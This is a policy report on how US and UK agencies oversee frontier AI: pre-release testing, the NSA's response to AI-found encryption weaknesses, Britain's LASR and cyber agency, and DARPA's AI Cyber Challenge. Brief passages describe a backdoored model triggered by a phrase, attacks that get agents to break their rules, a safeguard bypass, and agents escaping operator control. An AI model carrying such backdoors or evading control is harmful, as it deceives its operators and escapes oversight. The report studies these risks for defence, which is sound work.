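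VandeHei's report deserves some weight because he wrote it after a week of meetings in Washington and San Francisco, and because the labs' private talks with the NSA about encryption had also stayed secret for months. But he names no models and gives no source for the claim. "Several" could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and if so, much of the news is old. The meaning of "rejected" is also unclear, since the order gives officials no power to reject a model. They may have declined to approve a list of partners, asked a company to wait or threatened export controls, which would leave the company with very different amounts of choice.

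### How voluntary the program is

Critics from different political camps reached the same conclusion within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order "de facto" licensing after the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at more length. OpenAI agreed to a request for a limited launch two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI surely knew about this, so the export controls worked as a threat to everyone, whatever officials intended.

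Just Security made a legal argument on the other side that is also sound, but limited. It said that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The June order has neither. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which rest on separate legal powers, and these were enough to make two models unavailable to all customers for 19 days. The government also has influence through contracts, research funding and access to classified work.

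The controls on Fable 5 came ten days after the order, when there was no framework for Anthropic to join or refuse, and a specific security warning seems to have prompted them. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far when it describes the administration as punishing companies for failing to comply with its requests. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The episode shows that a developer can release a model without review and lose it afterwards, so a sensible company will ask officials first, even though the order doesn't require it.

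The program is voluntary by law, but in practice it is close to compulsory for the few American companies with the strongest closed models. Smaller American developers probably have a real choice, mostly because nobody in government is paying attention to their models. That could change. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect dangerous models, and Cooksey reported that many in the industry fear a move to such a system. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, wants the work in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned."

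### Where the process can fail

The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and the review could be too short.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid testing is to refuse it. This breaks no rule, and officials may not know that a dangerous model exists until it is on sale. Export controls can then remove a closed model from use, which seriously disrupts its users, but they do little about an open model that people have already copied. This gap matters more as other developers catch up. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models on cybersecurity in two security evaluations.

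The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so the benchmark would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but can give a novice competent help with a dangerous virus. CAISI's work covers biology and chemical weapons, so it could still catch such a model if the developer has signed an agreement with it. The "national security risks" in the leaked definition might be broader than the order's wording, but outsiders cannot tell because the term is undefined and the text is secret. The public can no longer check CAISI's work either, because officials told CAISI in June to pause its reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

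The time testers need depends on what they are trying to learn. Mythos found vulnerabilities in hours, so 30 days should be enough to find out that a model is a strong hacker. Showing that its safeguards will work is harder, because testers have to anticipate how millions of users might try to get around them. Anthropic believed it had protected Fable 5, but the reported bypass became a problem within days of release. A month is also a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks, so there will be pressure to finish testing sooner.

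Even the length of the window is uncertain. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, noted that the GPT-5.6 case left open when the period begins, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposed that release go ahead by default at that point unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also warned that further training after the main training run can be cheap and may change what a model can do. If Heron's developer improved the model's hacking skills in July, the agencies' April findings would no longer describe the model in use, and nothing leaked from the framework suggests that the developer would have to submit it for testing again.

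## How the NSA responded to the 2026 findings on encryption

The most serious AI discovery known to have reached the NSA in 2026 came from AI companies' own tests rather than a government review. VandeHei reported that, beginning that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind some encryption. The public did not learn of this until the end of the year.

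### What the companies found

Encryption protects bank logins, phone calls and military messages. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried and failed for decades to solve them.

A weakness in encryption is usually a matter of degree. If the best attack on a system would take a trillion years of computing and someone finds a way to do it in a billion, cryptographers would say the system is weaker, and some would call it broken. The attack would still be too slow to use, but they would worry because the next improvement might come soon.

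In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the remedy is to replace the affected encryption. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. VandeHei gave a more worrying account, writing that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true, since few attackers have as much computing power as a leading AI company.

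NIST has already issued standards for a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. These future machines could solve some of the mathematical problems behind older encryption much faster than today's computers. The new standards use different mathematics, and the companies said these do not share the weaknesses.

Many people confused the private findings with research that Anthropic published on 30 November, describing a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning to this research. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) called the connection unclear, because the NSA had mentioned several companies and had left the new standards unchanged in its guidance. The companies later confirmed that the two were unrelated.

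### From private reports to a public warning

While the findings were secret, the NSA continued its existing push for post-quantum encryption. On 1 October it announced new measures for national security systems (NSA, 2026). It cited Executive Order 14412, which President Trump had signed in June to speed up the switch to post-quantum encryption, and the threat from quantum computers. On 4 November it joined Australia's cyber agency and CISA in publishing questions for organizations to ask their suppliers. It isn't known whether the companies' reports made the NSA act sooner.

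During the same months, the administration asked the companies to pause their research on the subject. One fear among intelligence officials, VandeHei wrote, was that China could steal the work and use it to attack encryption. The AI companies are responsible for their own security, so any new result on their computers would be another target for spies.

The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected. It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the agency told them to list the encryption they use, plan for equipment they cannot update, and remove several methods it does not approve for these systems. Stronger versions of some older methods could serve as a stopgap. Under an existing requirement, new purchases for these systems had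 to use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January, 30 days after the warning.

The NSA also said there was reason to hurry even if no one can break encryption today, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A foreign service could copy an encrypted file in 2026 that names an informant and read it in 2031, when the informant might still be in danger.

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call for a faster transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Richard Horne, the head of Britain's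 NCSC, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

In their statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

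### Whether the companies paused

The New York Times first reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Accounts differ on what happened next:

- The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs.
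- Reuters, in a report carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had come almost to a standstill in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.
- VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.
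- Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement and did not deny one. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

Reuters gives the most specific account, and it is probably right that all three companies cut back. Its account may also be consistent with the joint statement, because a company can stop looking for new attacks and still measure what each new model can do. Outsiders can't tell how much research ended without knowing which activities the NSA asked the companies to stop.

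Reuters' sources said the NSA had also shared proposed rules with the companies, under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

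The clearance rule would be hard to apply to AI companies because they employ many foreigners, and normally only US citizens qualify for clearance. The rule's legal basis is also unclear, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could more easily claim control over the work of a small team that the NSA supervises. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research in this way.

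### What the NSA added

VandeHei concluded that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models adversarially and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim about testing is too strong, since CAISI tests such models too, but the claim about an encryption crisis is more convincing.

When a company reports a weakness in encryption, someone has to check the mathematics, estimate how much computing power an attack would need, and judge how quickly others could improve the attack. The NSA has done this kind of work for decades and describes itself as the country's largest employer of mathematicians. It may also know what foreign code-breakers can already do, which would help it decide whether a threat is immediate. CAISI, a small testing center, has nothing comparable, but its parent body, NIST, has cryptographic expertise and sets the civilian encryption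 standards. The government could therefore have given a civilian agency a much larger part in judging the risk to ordinary users.

The NSA also had existing relationships with the companies and secure places to discuss the findings, which probably made the companies more comfortable sharing details. But the companies also reported to CAISI, a civilian institute, so the NSA's advantage was in what it could do after receiving the findings.

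The NSA has no known power to order a company to stop mathematical research. It made a request, and if Reuters is right, three of the world's most powerful AI companies complied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it. The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. None of them would want to be the source of a successful attack on the internet, and they had seen the government take Anthropic's models offline in June.

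The NSA's long-term funding also helped. The agency could publish detailed instructions on 2 December because it had been preparing to switch to post-quantum encryption for years and already had a list of approved methods and a purchasing deadline. An institute that started work on the problem in the summer would have had much less to offer.

From the outside, computing power appears to be the weakest part of the government's position. The companies believe that a large enough computation could break some encryption, and they own the machines and models they would use to try it. There is no public sign that the NSA has tested this independently. If it has not, officials are relying on the companies to tell them how close the danger is.

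### The cost of secrecy

For months almost nobody outside the government and the companies knew about the findings. This gave possible attackers less reason to look in the same places and gave officials time to check the work, but most organizations planned their defenses without knowing why those defenses had become more urgent. A power company that bought equipment in September might have chosen differently had it known about the findings, since the NSA warned in December that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacement.

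The NSA's eventual warning was confusing. The agency called for immediate action on the same day that it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and none of them identified the affected encryption. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By the end of the week, an American official had told reporters that "people don't need to hoard food."

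*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), by the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian, describes how little the public was told. NIST issued one short statement, late on 3 December, that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. Soghoian understood that the outside experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Other experts had to guess, partly from the methods that the NSA had told operators to remove. The most useful public source was therefore the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known of the weaknesses and kept them to itself. He had no evidence that it had, and only people with access to classified information could answer. A civilian agency with no spying mission would not have faced the same suspicion.

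He also worried that panic would lead organizations to replace their encryption too quickly. A rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down.

One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause may already have used up much of the American lead. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

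Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argued in more detail for continuing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wrote that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully but should not slow the work, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. People trust encryption because it has survived attacks, so if researchers stop attacking it, they also stop learning which systems deserve that trust. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which suggests they had some reservations about the NSA's approach.

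The NSA's best reply is that a result could be stolen once someone produces it, and a Chinese laboratory might take much longer than 90 days to find the same weakness on its own. But a pause of a few months cannot protect the internet by itself, because replacing its encryption will take years. The pause helps only if organizations use it to replace their encryption faster, and most of them did not know about the danger until December.

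Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research on the new standards, which the whole world is being told to adopt. Anthropic shared its November findings about these standards with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing. Within days, independent experts concluded that the attack was not practical. This was an easier case than the secret findings because publication put nobody at immediate risk. But if the pause also covers work of this kind, the NSA could be delaying the discovery of flaws in the encryption it wants everyone to use.

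## The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research and its cyber agency

Britain's intelligence agencies do much of their public work on AI alongside civilians. GCHQ and the NCSC are partners in LASR, which pays university researchers to study how attackers could subvert AI systems and helps small firms build defenses. The NCSC also bases some of its advice on tests by the civilian UK AISI.

### How LASR works

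Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, announced LASR on 25 November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defense in London. He spent most of the speech on Russian cyberattacks and presented the laboratory as Britain's way of staying ahead in a "new AI arms race." The laboratory started with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security projects across government departments. It is a partnership of several institutions with a shared workspace in east London, although McFadden placed it "at the University of Oxford" in *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*.

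The government intended the £8.2 million to bring in more money. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* calls this a "catalytic" model, in which public money pays for the first researchers and companies then add money of their own. Companies that join get access to specialists and government contacts they would struggle to assemble alone. Markson's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024) reports that the government also wanted foreign partners, starting with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States.

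Plexal's *LASR work commences* and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describe most of the partners' jobs:

- Oxford trains doctoral students in five departments, from computer science to physics. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) studies AI supply chains, meaning the data, models and software from other suppliers that go into an AI system.
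- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, researches how to find weaknesses in models and detect tampering. It also organizes research at other universities in Britain and allied countries.
- Queen's University Belfast connects researchers with companies. Its existing projects include making AI malware detectors harder to fool.
- Plexal, an innovation company, recruits start-ups and larger firms and runs the programs for them.
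- GCHQ and the NCSC know what foreign hackers are attempting, so they can tell researchers which problems matter most. The partners have not described the agencies' tasks in more detail.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defense ministry's research arm, has no publicly described job in LASR.

The government's list of partners at launch included Dstl and the UK AISI, but the University of Oxford's list included neither. The two bodies may have advised on the project without helping to run it.

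### From a question to a result

LASR has not published a full account of how it chooses projects, but the general route is visible. Hidden backdoors illustrate it. A backdoor is behavior that an attacker trains into a model and can later trigger with a particular input. An electricity company might download a free model to sort its fault reports. The model could work well for a year, then mark a serious fault as harmless because the report contains a certain phrase.

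The NCSC publishes a "research problem book," a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on, and added a chapter on AI in October 2026. University teams with no contacts in intelligence can use it to find out what the agency wants to know.

The Turing Institute could then find a team at another university to study the question, or an Oxford supervisor could give it to a doctoral student. The student would train some models with known backdoors, try several ways of finding the backdoors, and measure each method's success and false alarm rates.

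If the student finds a general method for detecting backdoors, it is worth publishing, because other researchers will look for its mistakes and a start-up working with Plexal could turn it into a product. But if the team used the method to find a backdoor in a model that a government department was using, officials would want to keep that result secret, at least until they had replaced the model. They might keep any evidence of who planted the backdoor secret for much longer.

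LASR mentions "agreed safeguards" for its partnerships, but it has not published its rules for restricting results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work stays secret. Much of the work probably has to be open, since doctoral students need a thesis that outside examiners can read.

### What LASR has produced

Six months after the launch, McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, reported that LASR had funded ten doctoral students at Oxford, nine researchers at the Turing Institute and research at eight other universities, including Queen's and Lancaster. He promised an extra £7 million for the next financial year, bringing the announced total to just over £15 million. This seems to be the latest sum the government has announced for LASR.

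The research is harder to find. In March 2026 LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* had three topics (supply chains, AI agents and computing infrastructure) and no list of papers. In May, LASR's home page still had Latin filler text where the doctoral openings should have been. A neglected website is weak evidence about the science, since academics publish in journals and at conferences, and the first doctoral students have probably not had time to finish. But nobody outside the partnership can easily count what the public money has paid for.

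GCSCC's *AI Security Research Showcases*, the program of an Oxford event, describes some of the work in progress. A Queen's researcher spoke about attacks that get AI agents to break their own rules, and an Oxford researcher presented a new way of describing threats to AI. Two Plexal speakers covered the British market for AI security and the effect of AI on the security of critical infrastructure.

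LASR's work with start-ups is better documented. Its first program, LASR Validate, accepted six small firms in 2025. One of them, Fendr, builds tools that stop sensitive data from leaking when staff use chatbots. LASR connected the firms with researchers and public officials so the firms could test their assumptions about what customers needed.

A second program, on AI agents, ran for ten weeks from late August 2025. According to Plexal, successful applicants got funding, mentoring and tools. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) also lists a secure place to test their products. LASR chose three firms in early 2026 for a third program, on supply chains. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names them as Mind Foundry, Secure Agentics and Tikos Technologies. Tikos examines a model's internal workings for weaknesses, which is closely related to the backdoor problem described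 above.

Ten weeks is probably too short to show that a product would stop a skilled state hacker, though it is long enough to build a demonstration. LASR has described the firms' products but has not published test results for them.

### How much private money came in

Cisco, the American networking company, became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. McFadden said Cisco would work with GCHQ and the NCSC, run challenges around the country and build a demonstration site in northwest England. Cisco later co-sponsored the supply-chain program with the government, but neither its *Strengthening AI Security* nor the government's announcements give an amount for Cisco's contribution. LASR has not published a total for private investment.

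This makes it impossible to tell whether the catalytic model has worked. If Cisco put in £5 million, the model would look fairly successful, but if Cisco mainly lent staff and software, the government would still be paying for nearly everything. The partnership's public announcements name no other large company as a sponsor, which suggests that private money has come in slowly.

Weak demand could be one reason, since a company is unlikely to pay for research into products it does not expect to sell. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined a LASR discussion at a security conference in San Francisco in 2025. Plexal's summary, *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable* (2025), reported that investment in AI security was nearly doubling each year but few organizations were buying the products. The participants thought governments could help by setting standards and buying secure AI themselves.

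### The NCSC's forecasts and the events that overtook them

A team of analysts at the NCSC assesses cyber threats to Britain using classified intelligence, information from companies, academic work and public sources. A university group would have no classified intelligence and only the information that companies chose to share. The NCSC team's published forecasts on AI have become outdated quickly.

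In May 2025 McFadden announced the declassification of an intelligence assessment that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more intense in the coming years. The assessment was right about the direction, but it came out before any model like Mythos existed. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, some of which experts had missed for over two decades. By June the Five Eyes agencies were warning that AI would transform hacking within months. The NCSC has since published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028.

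When the agency published its annual report on 3 November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He thought the danger was that attackers could now find and use old weaknesses on an enormous scale, not that AI had created new kinds of attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to the surge in newly discovered flaws but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their use by attackers.

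Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using software designed for authorized security tests, which has AI agents carry out the hacking. The two statements may be compatible, because the agents mostly exploited well-known weaknesses, while the earlier remark concerned the many newly found ones. Still, anyone relying on the annual report would have expected the wave of attacks to come later than it did.

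The November warning also matters for the American testing program, because the NCSC partly blamed "cheap, capable open models," which the White House's framework leaves out.

### Guidance and the response to Mythos

The NCSC gives practical advice, often with other agencies, and contributed to the NSA's 2024 guidance on running AI systems securely. The UK government also wrote a code of practice with baseline security requirements for AI, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in May 2025 for organizations in all countries, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government announces that cyber will be a target for growth* (2025). A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting standard, a guide to applying it, and work on a method for checking whether an organization complies.

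Standards are slow to write, and companies can usually ignore them. But a hospital buying an AI tool can require the supplier to meet a standard more easily than it can require the supplier to follow a page of general advice. The unfinished method for checking compliance is therefore the most useful part of this work.

Ministers responded to Mythos within weeks. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the science secretary wrote an open letter urging businesses to improve their defenses. Jarvis then announced £90 million for cyber resilience, which the government said it would spend over three years through existing science department and NCSC schemes. He also invited AI companies to build defensive tools with the state, arguing that commercial products alone could not protect critical networks. The government would contribute classified intelligence, and the companies would contribute engineers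 and speed.

The first result came by October 2026, when two pilot projects had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. For comparison, Horne noted in November that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

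The NCSC and the UK AISI are also working out how the government should respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. An agent that escapes its operator's control can spread faster than most emergency plans assume. Planning for this requires both the UK AISI's research into why agents misbehave and the NCSC's experience helping organizations recover from intrusions. Ministers are considering whether new cybersecurity legislation should require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses.

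### Who does what, and where the work overlaps

The three bodies have different main jobs.

| Body | Where it sits | Main question about AI | What the public mostly sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR | A partnership of government, universities and Plexal | How can people protect AI systems from attack? | Programs for start-ups, some research talks |
| NCSC | Part of GCHQ | How are attackers using AI, and what should organizations do? | Threat assessments, warnings, guidance |
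| UK AISI | The science department | What can frontier models do, and can people control them? | Results of evaluations, research, grants |

The boundary between LASR and the UK AISI is the least clear. The day after LASR's launch, a telecoms journalist wrote in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) that the AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. This was a fair point, and the overlap has since grown. The UK AISI now offers its own grants of up to £200,000 for work that includes protecting critical industries and preventing misuse of AI (UK government, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*).

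LASR has also moved toward the institute's subject. It defines AI security as protecting AI from "cyber threats and malicious attacks," which does not cover an agent that ignores its instructions when no hacker is involved. But Secure Agentics, one of the firms LASR chose, sells a system that detects both compromised agents and misaligned ones, whose behavior no longer matches what people want from them.

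The overlap is probably not very wasteful, because the sums are small and a researcher turned down by one funder can try the other. The UK AISI also works in a large area that LASR does not appear to cover. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the AISI was studying whether models could evade human control, and that a consortium it supports was distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI aligned with human goals. That program is larger than everything the government has announced for LASR.

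When the government renamed the UK AISI in February 2025, it also linked the institute more closely with the national security community, with which it already cooperated. GCHQ's director had advised the institute's predecessor in 2023, and the government had listed the institute as a LASR partner at the laboratory's launch. In January 2025, Vallance (2025), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, told Parliament that the institute was already working with LASR and the NCSC and coordinating "where there are shared objectives." The February announcement made this relationship more prominent and probably made it easier for staff on both sides to justify spending time on it.

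### Whether Britain has joined the two kinds of body

The best example of the cooperation came on 1 December 2026. The UK AISI had built a difficult hacking test called Zero Energy, a simulated network that models try to break into. Testers often plant a flaw for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover a real weakness. Two models succeeded. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and install security updates within hours.

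The civilian institute measured the models' hacking ability, and the security agency told people how to respond. Both steps were public, so an IT manager could see why the advice had changed, whereas the American government keeps its hacking benchmark and threshold secret. The test used a simulated network, which may lack the alert staff of a real company, so it does not prove that the models could break into a well-defended business.

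Britain has in effect joined its security agency and its civilian institute on hacking, though they remain legally separate. The NCSC has no public role in deciding which models need testing, whereas the NSA's director effectively has that role in the United States. The two British bodies work together much less on loss of control, which is still mainly the institute's subject despite their new work on incidents.

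Nobody has published the terms on which the two sides share information. A developer that gives the UK AISI an unreleased model may therefore not know whether GCHQ, which has its own uses for a model that finds flaws, will also see the model or the results. A private rule may already exist, but a clear public one would make it easier for companies to cooperate with the institute.

Britain also depends on the US government for access to the leading closed models, most of which are American. The Cabinet Office said in October that the UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation after working with developers "and the US Government." The American export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and British testers would have been barred without an exemption. GCHQ's long relationship with the NSA may help Britain get such exemptions, which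 would be a practical reason for the civilian institute to stay close to the intelligence agencies.

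## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and capacity bought through research funding

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gets most of its expertise from people who don't work for it. Its program managers, who usually serve three to five years, choose a hard problem, define it precisely enough that outside teams can compete to solve it, and pay several of them to try. When a program ends, its manager tries to find someone who will use the results. LASR also relies on outside researchers, but DARPA has more than $4 billion a year to spend.

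The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is a well-documented example of capacity bought through research funding. DARPA wanted systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, without human help. Volunteers write much of this software, and hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), program manager Andrew Carney explained that many people were already trying to find flaws automatically but few were trying to fix them, so the competition rewarded fixes most.

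### The task and the scoring

The organizers copied real open-source programs and planted new flaws in them, modeled on old ones. If they had used known flaws, the answers might have been in a language model's training data. Planting flaws also let the organizers check the teams' findings against a list of the planted flaws.

Some tasks gave a team a whole program to search. Others gave it a recent change to a program and asked whether the change had introduced a flaw. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study by finalists and organizers, a team could earn points for four things:

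- Proof of a flaw, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave: 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removes the flaw without breaking the program: 3 to 6 points.
- A correct verdict on an automated bug report, since some of the reports were false: 0.5 to 1 point.
- A bundle that correctly matches the proof, patch and report for one flaw: up to 7 points, with a loss of up to 7 for a wrong match.

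For the first three, a team got full points for submitting immediately and half for submitting at the deadline. The organizers then reduced a team's score on each task according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. The reduction was only 6% if half were wrong and 13% if 60% were.

A team that immediately proved and patched a flaw would earn 8 points before any bundle points. If half its submissions on that task were wrong, it would keep about 7.5. A team that made no mistakes but submitted at the last minute would get 4. The scoring rewarded speed much more than accuracy, although the volunteers who maintain real software might prefer a slower system that wastes less of their time.

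### Who paid and who ran it

At the semifinal in August 2024, 42 teams worked on five programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx (Openwall, 2024). Together they found 22 of the planted flaws, or 37%, and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). One team also found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The top seven teams won $2 million each and went on to the final. DARPA required the finalists to publish their code to collect their prize money.

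ARPA-H, a US health research agency, joined the challenge in March 2024. It enlarged the prize fund and supplied contacts in health care, where a cyberattack can delay treatment. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Published figures for the total prize fund range from $29.5 million to $30.5 million.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, and Microsoft supported the teams with cloud computing. Google's engineers also helped design the tasks and built a trial system to test them (Google, 2024). The credits were small compared with the prize money, but the finalists depended on the companies' models. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

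DARPA also used outsiders to run the competition. A contractor, Kudu Dynamics, organized it and managed the data.

### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, which won, had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. They describe their system, Atlantis, in Kim, Han and colleagues' *ATLANTIS* (2025). Suppose a task concerns a program that reads image files, and a recent change lets an oversized image overwrite the program's memory. Atlantis would go through five steps:

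1. It assigns the task its own group of machines and a share of the remaining budget. A failure on this task should then leave the others running.
2. It starts several fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Random changes rarely produce a valid image, so language models analyze the code and write scripts that generate plausible ones.
3. When an image crashes the program, Atlantis repeats the crash in a copy of the judges' setup. It checks that the same image does not crash the version from before the change, and that the crash is not a duplicate of an earlier one.
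4. Eight patching agents, which use language models in different ways, try to write a fix. Atlantis rebuilds the program with a proposed fix, tries the image again and runs the program's own tests. It stops when a fix passes.
5. It submits the proof and the patch, and bundles them with any bug report about the same flaw.

Incomplete logs from the final show how much this filtering mattered. Atlantis produced 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed the organizers' checks. It then produced 47 patches, of which 41 passed.

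### What the final showed

The final began in June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Nobody could repair a system once it was running.

| Team | Final score | Planted flaws found | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 |
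| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 |

42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches. Theori lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have come second. One task, built on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the strongest systems.

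Zhang and colleagues concluded that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. They also ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the same programs in a laboratory. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, which is good evidence that language models helped. But a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have placed in the top three.

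### The figures and their corrections

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, of which the teams had found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). CyberScoop and others reported those percentages, and the Atlanta team's paper also uses the total of 70. The competition's administrator later reduced the total to 63, and an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The release mistakenly describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified," but it is the share of all planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

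These are combined results for seven systems. A software company that ran only Atlantis would have found 43 of the flaws.

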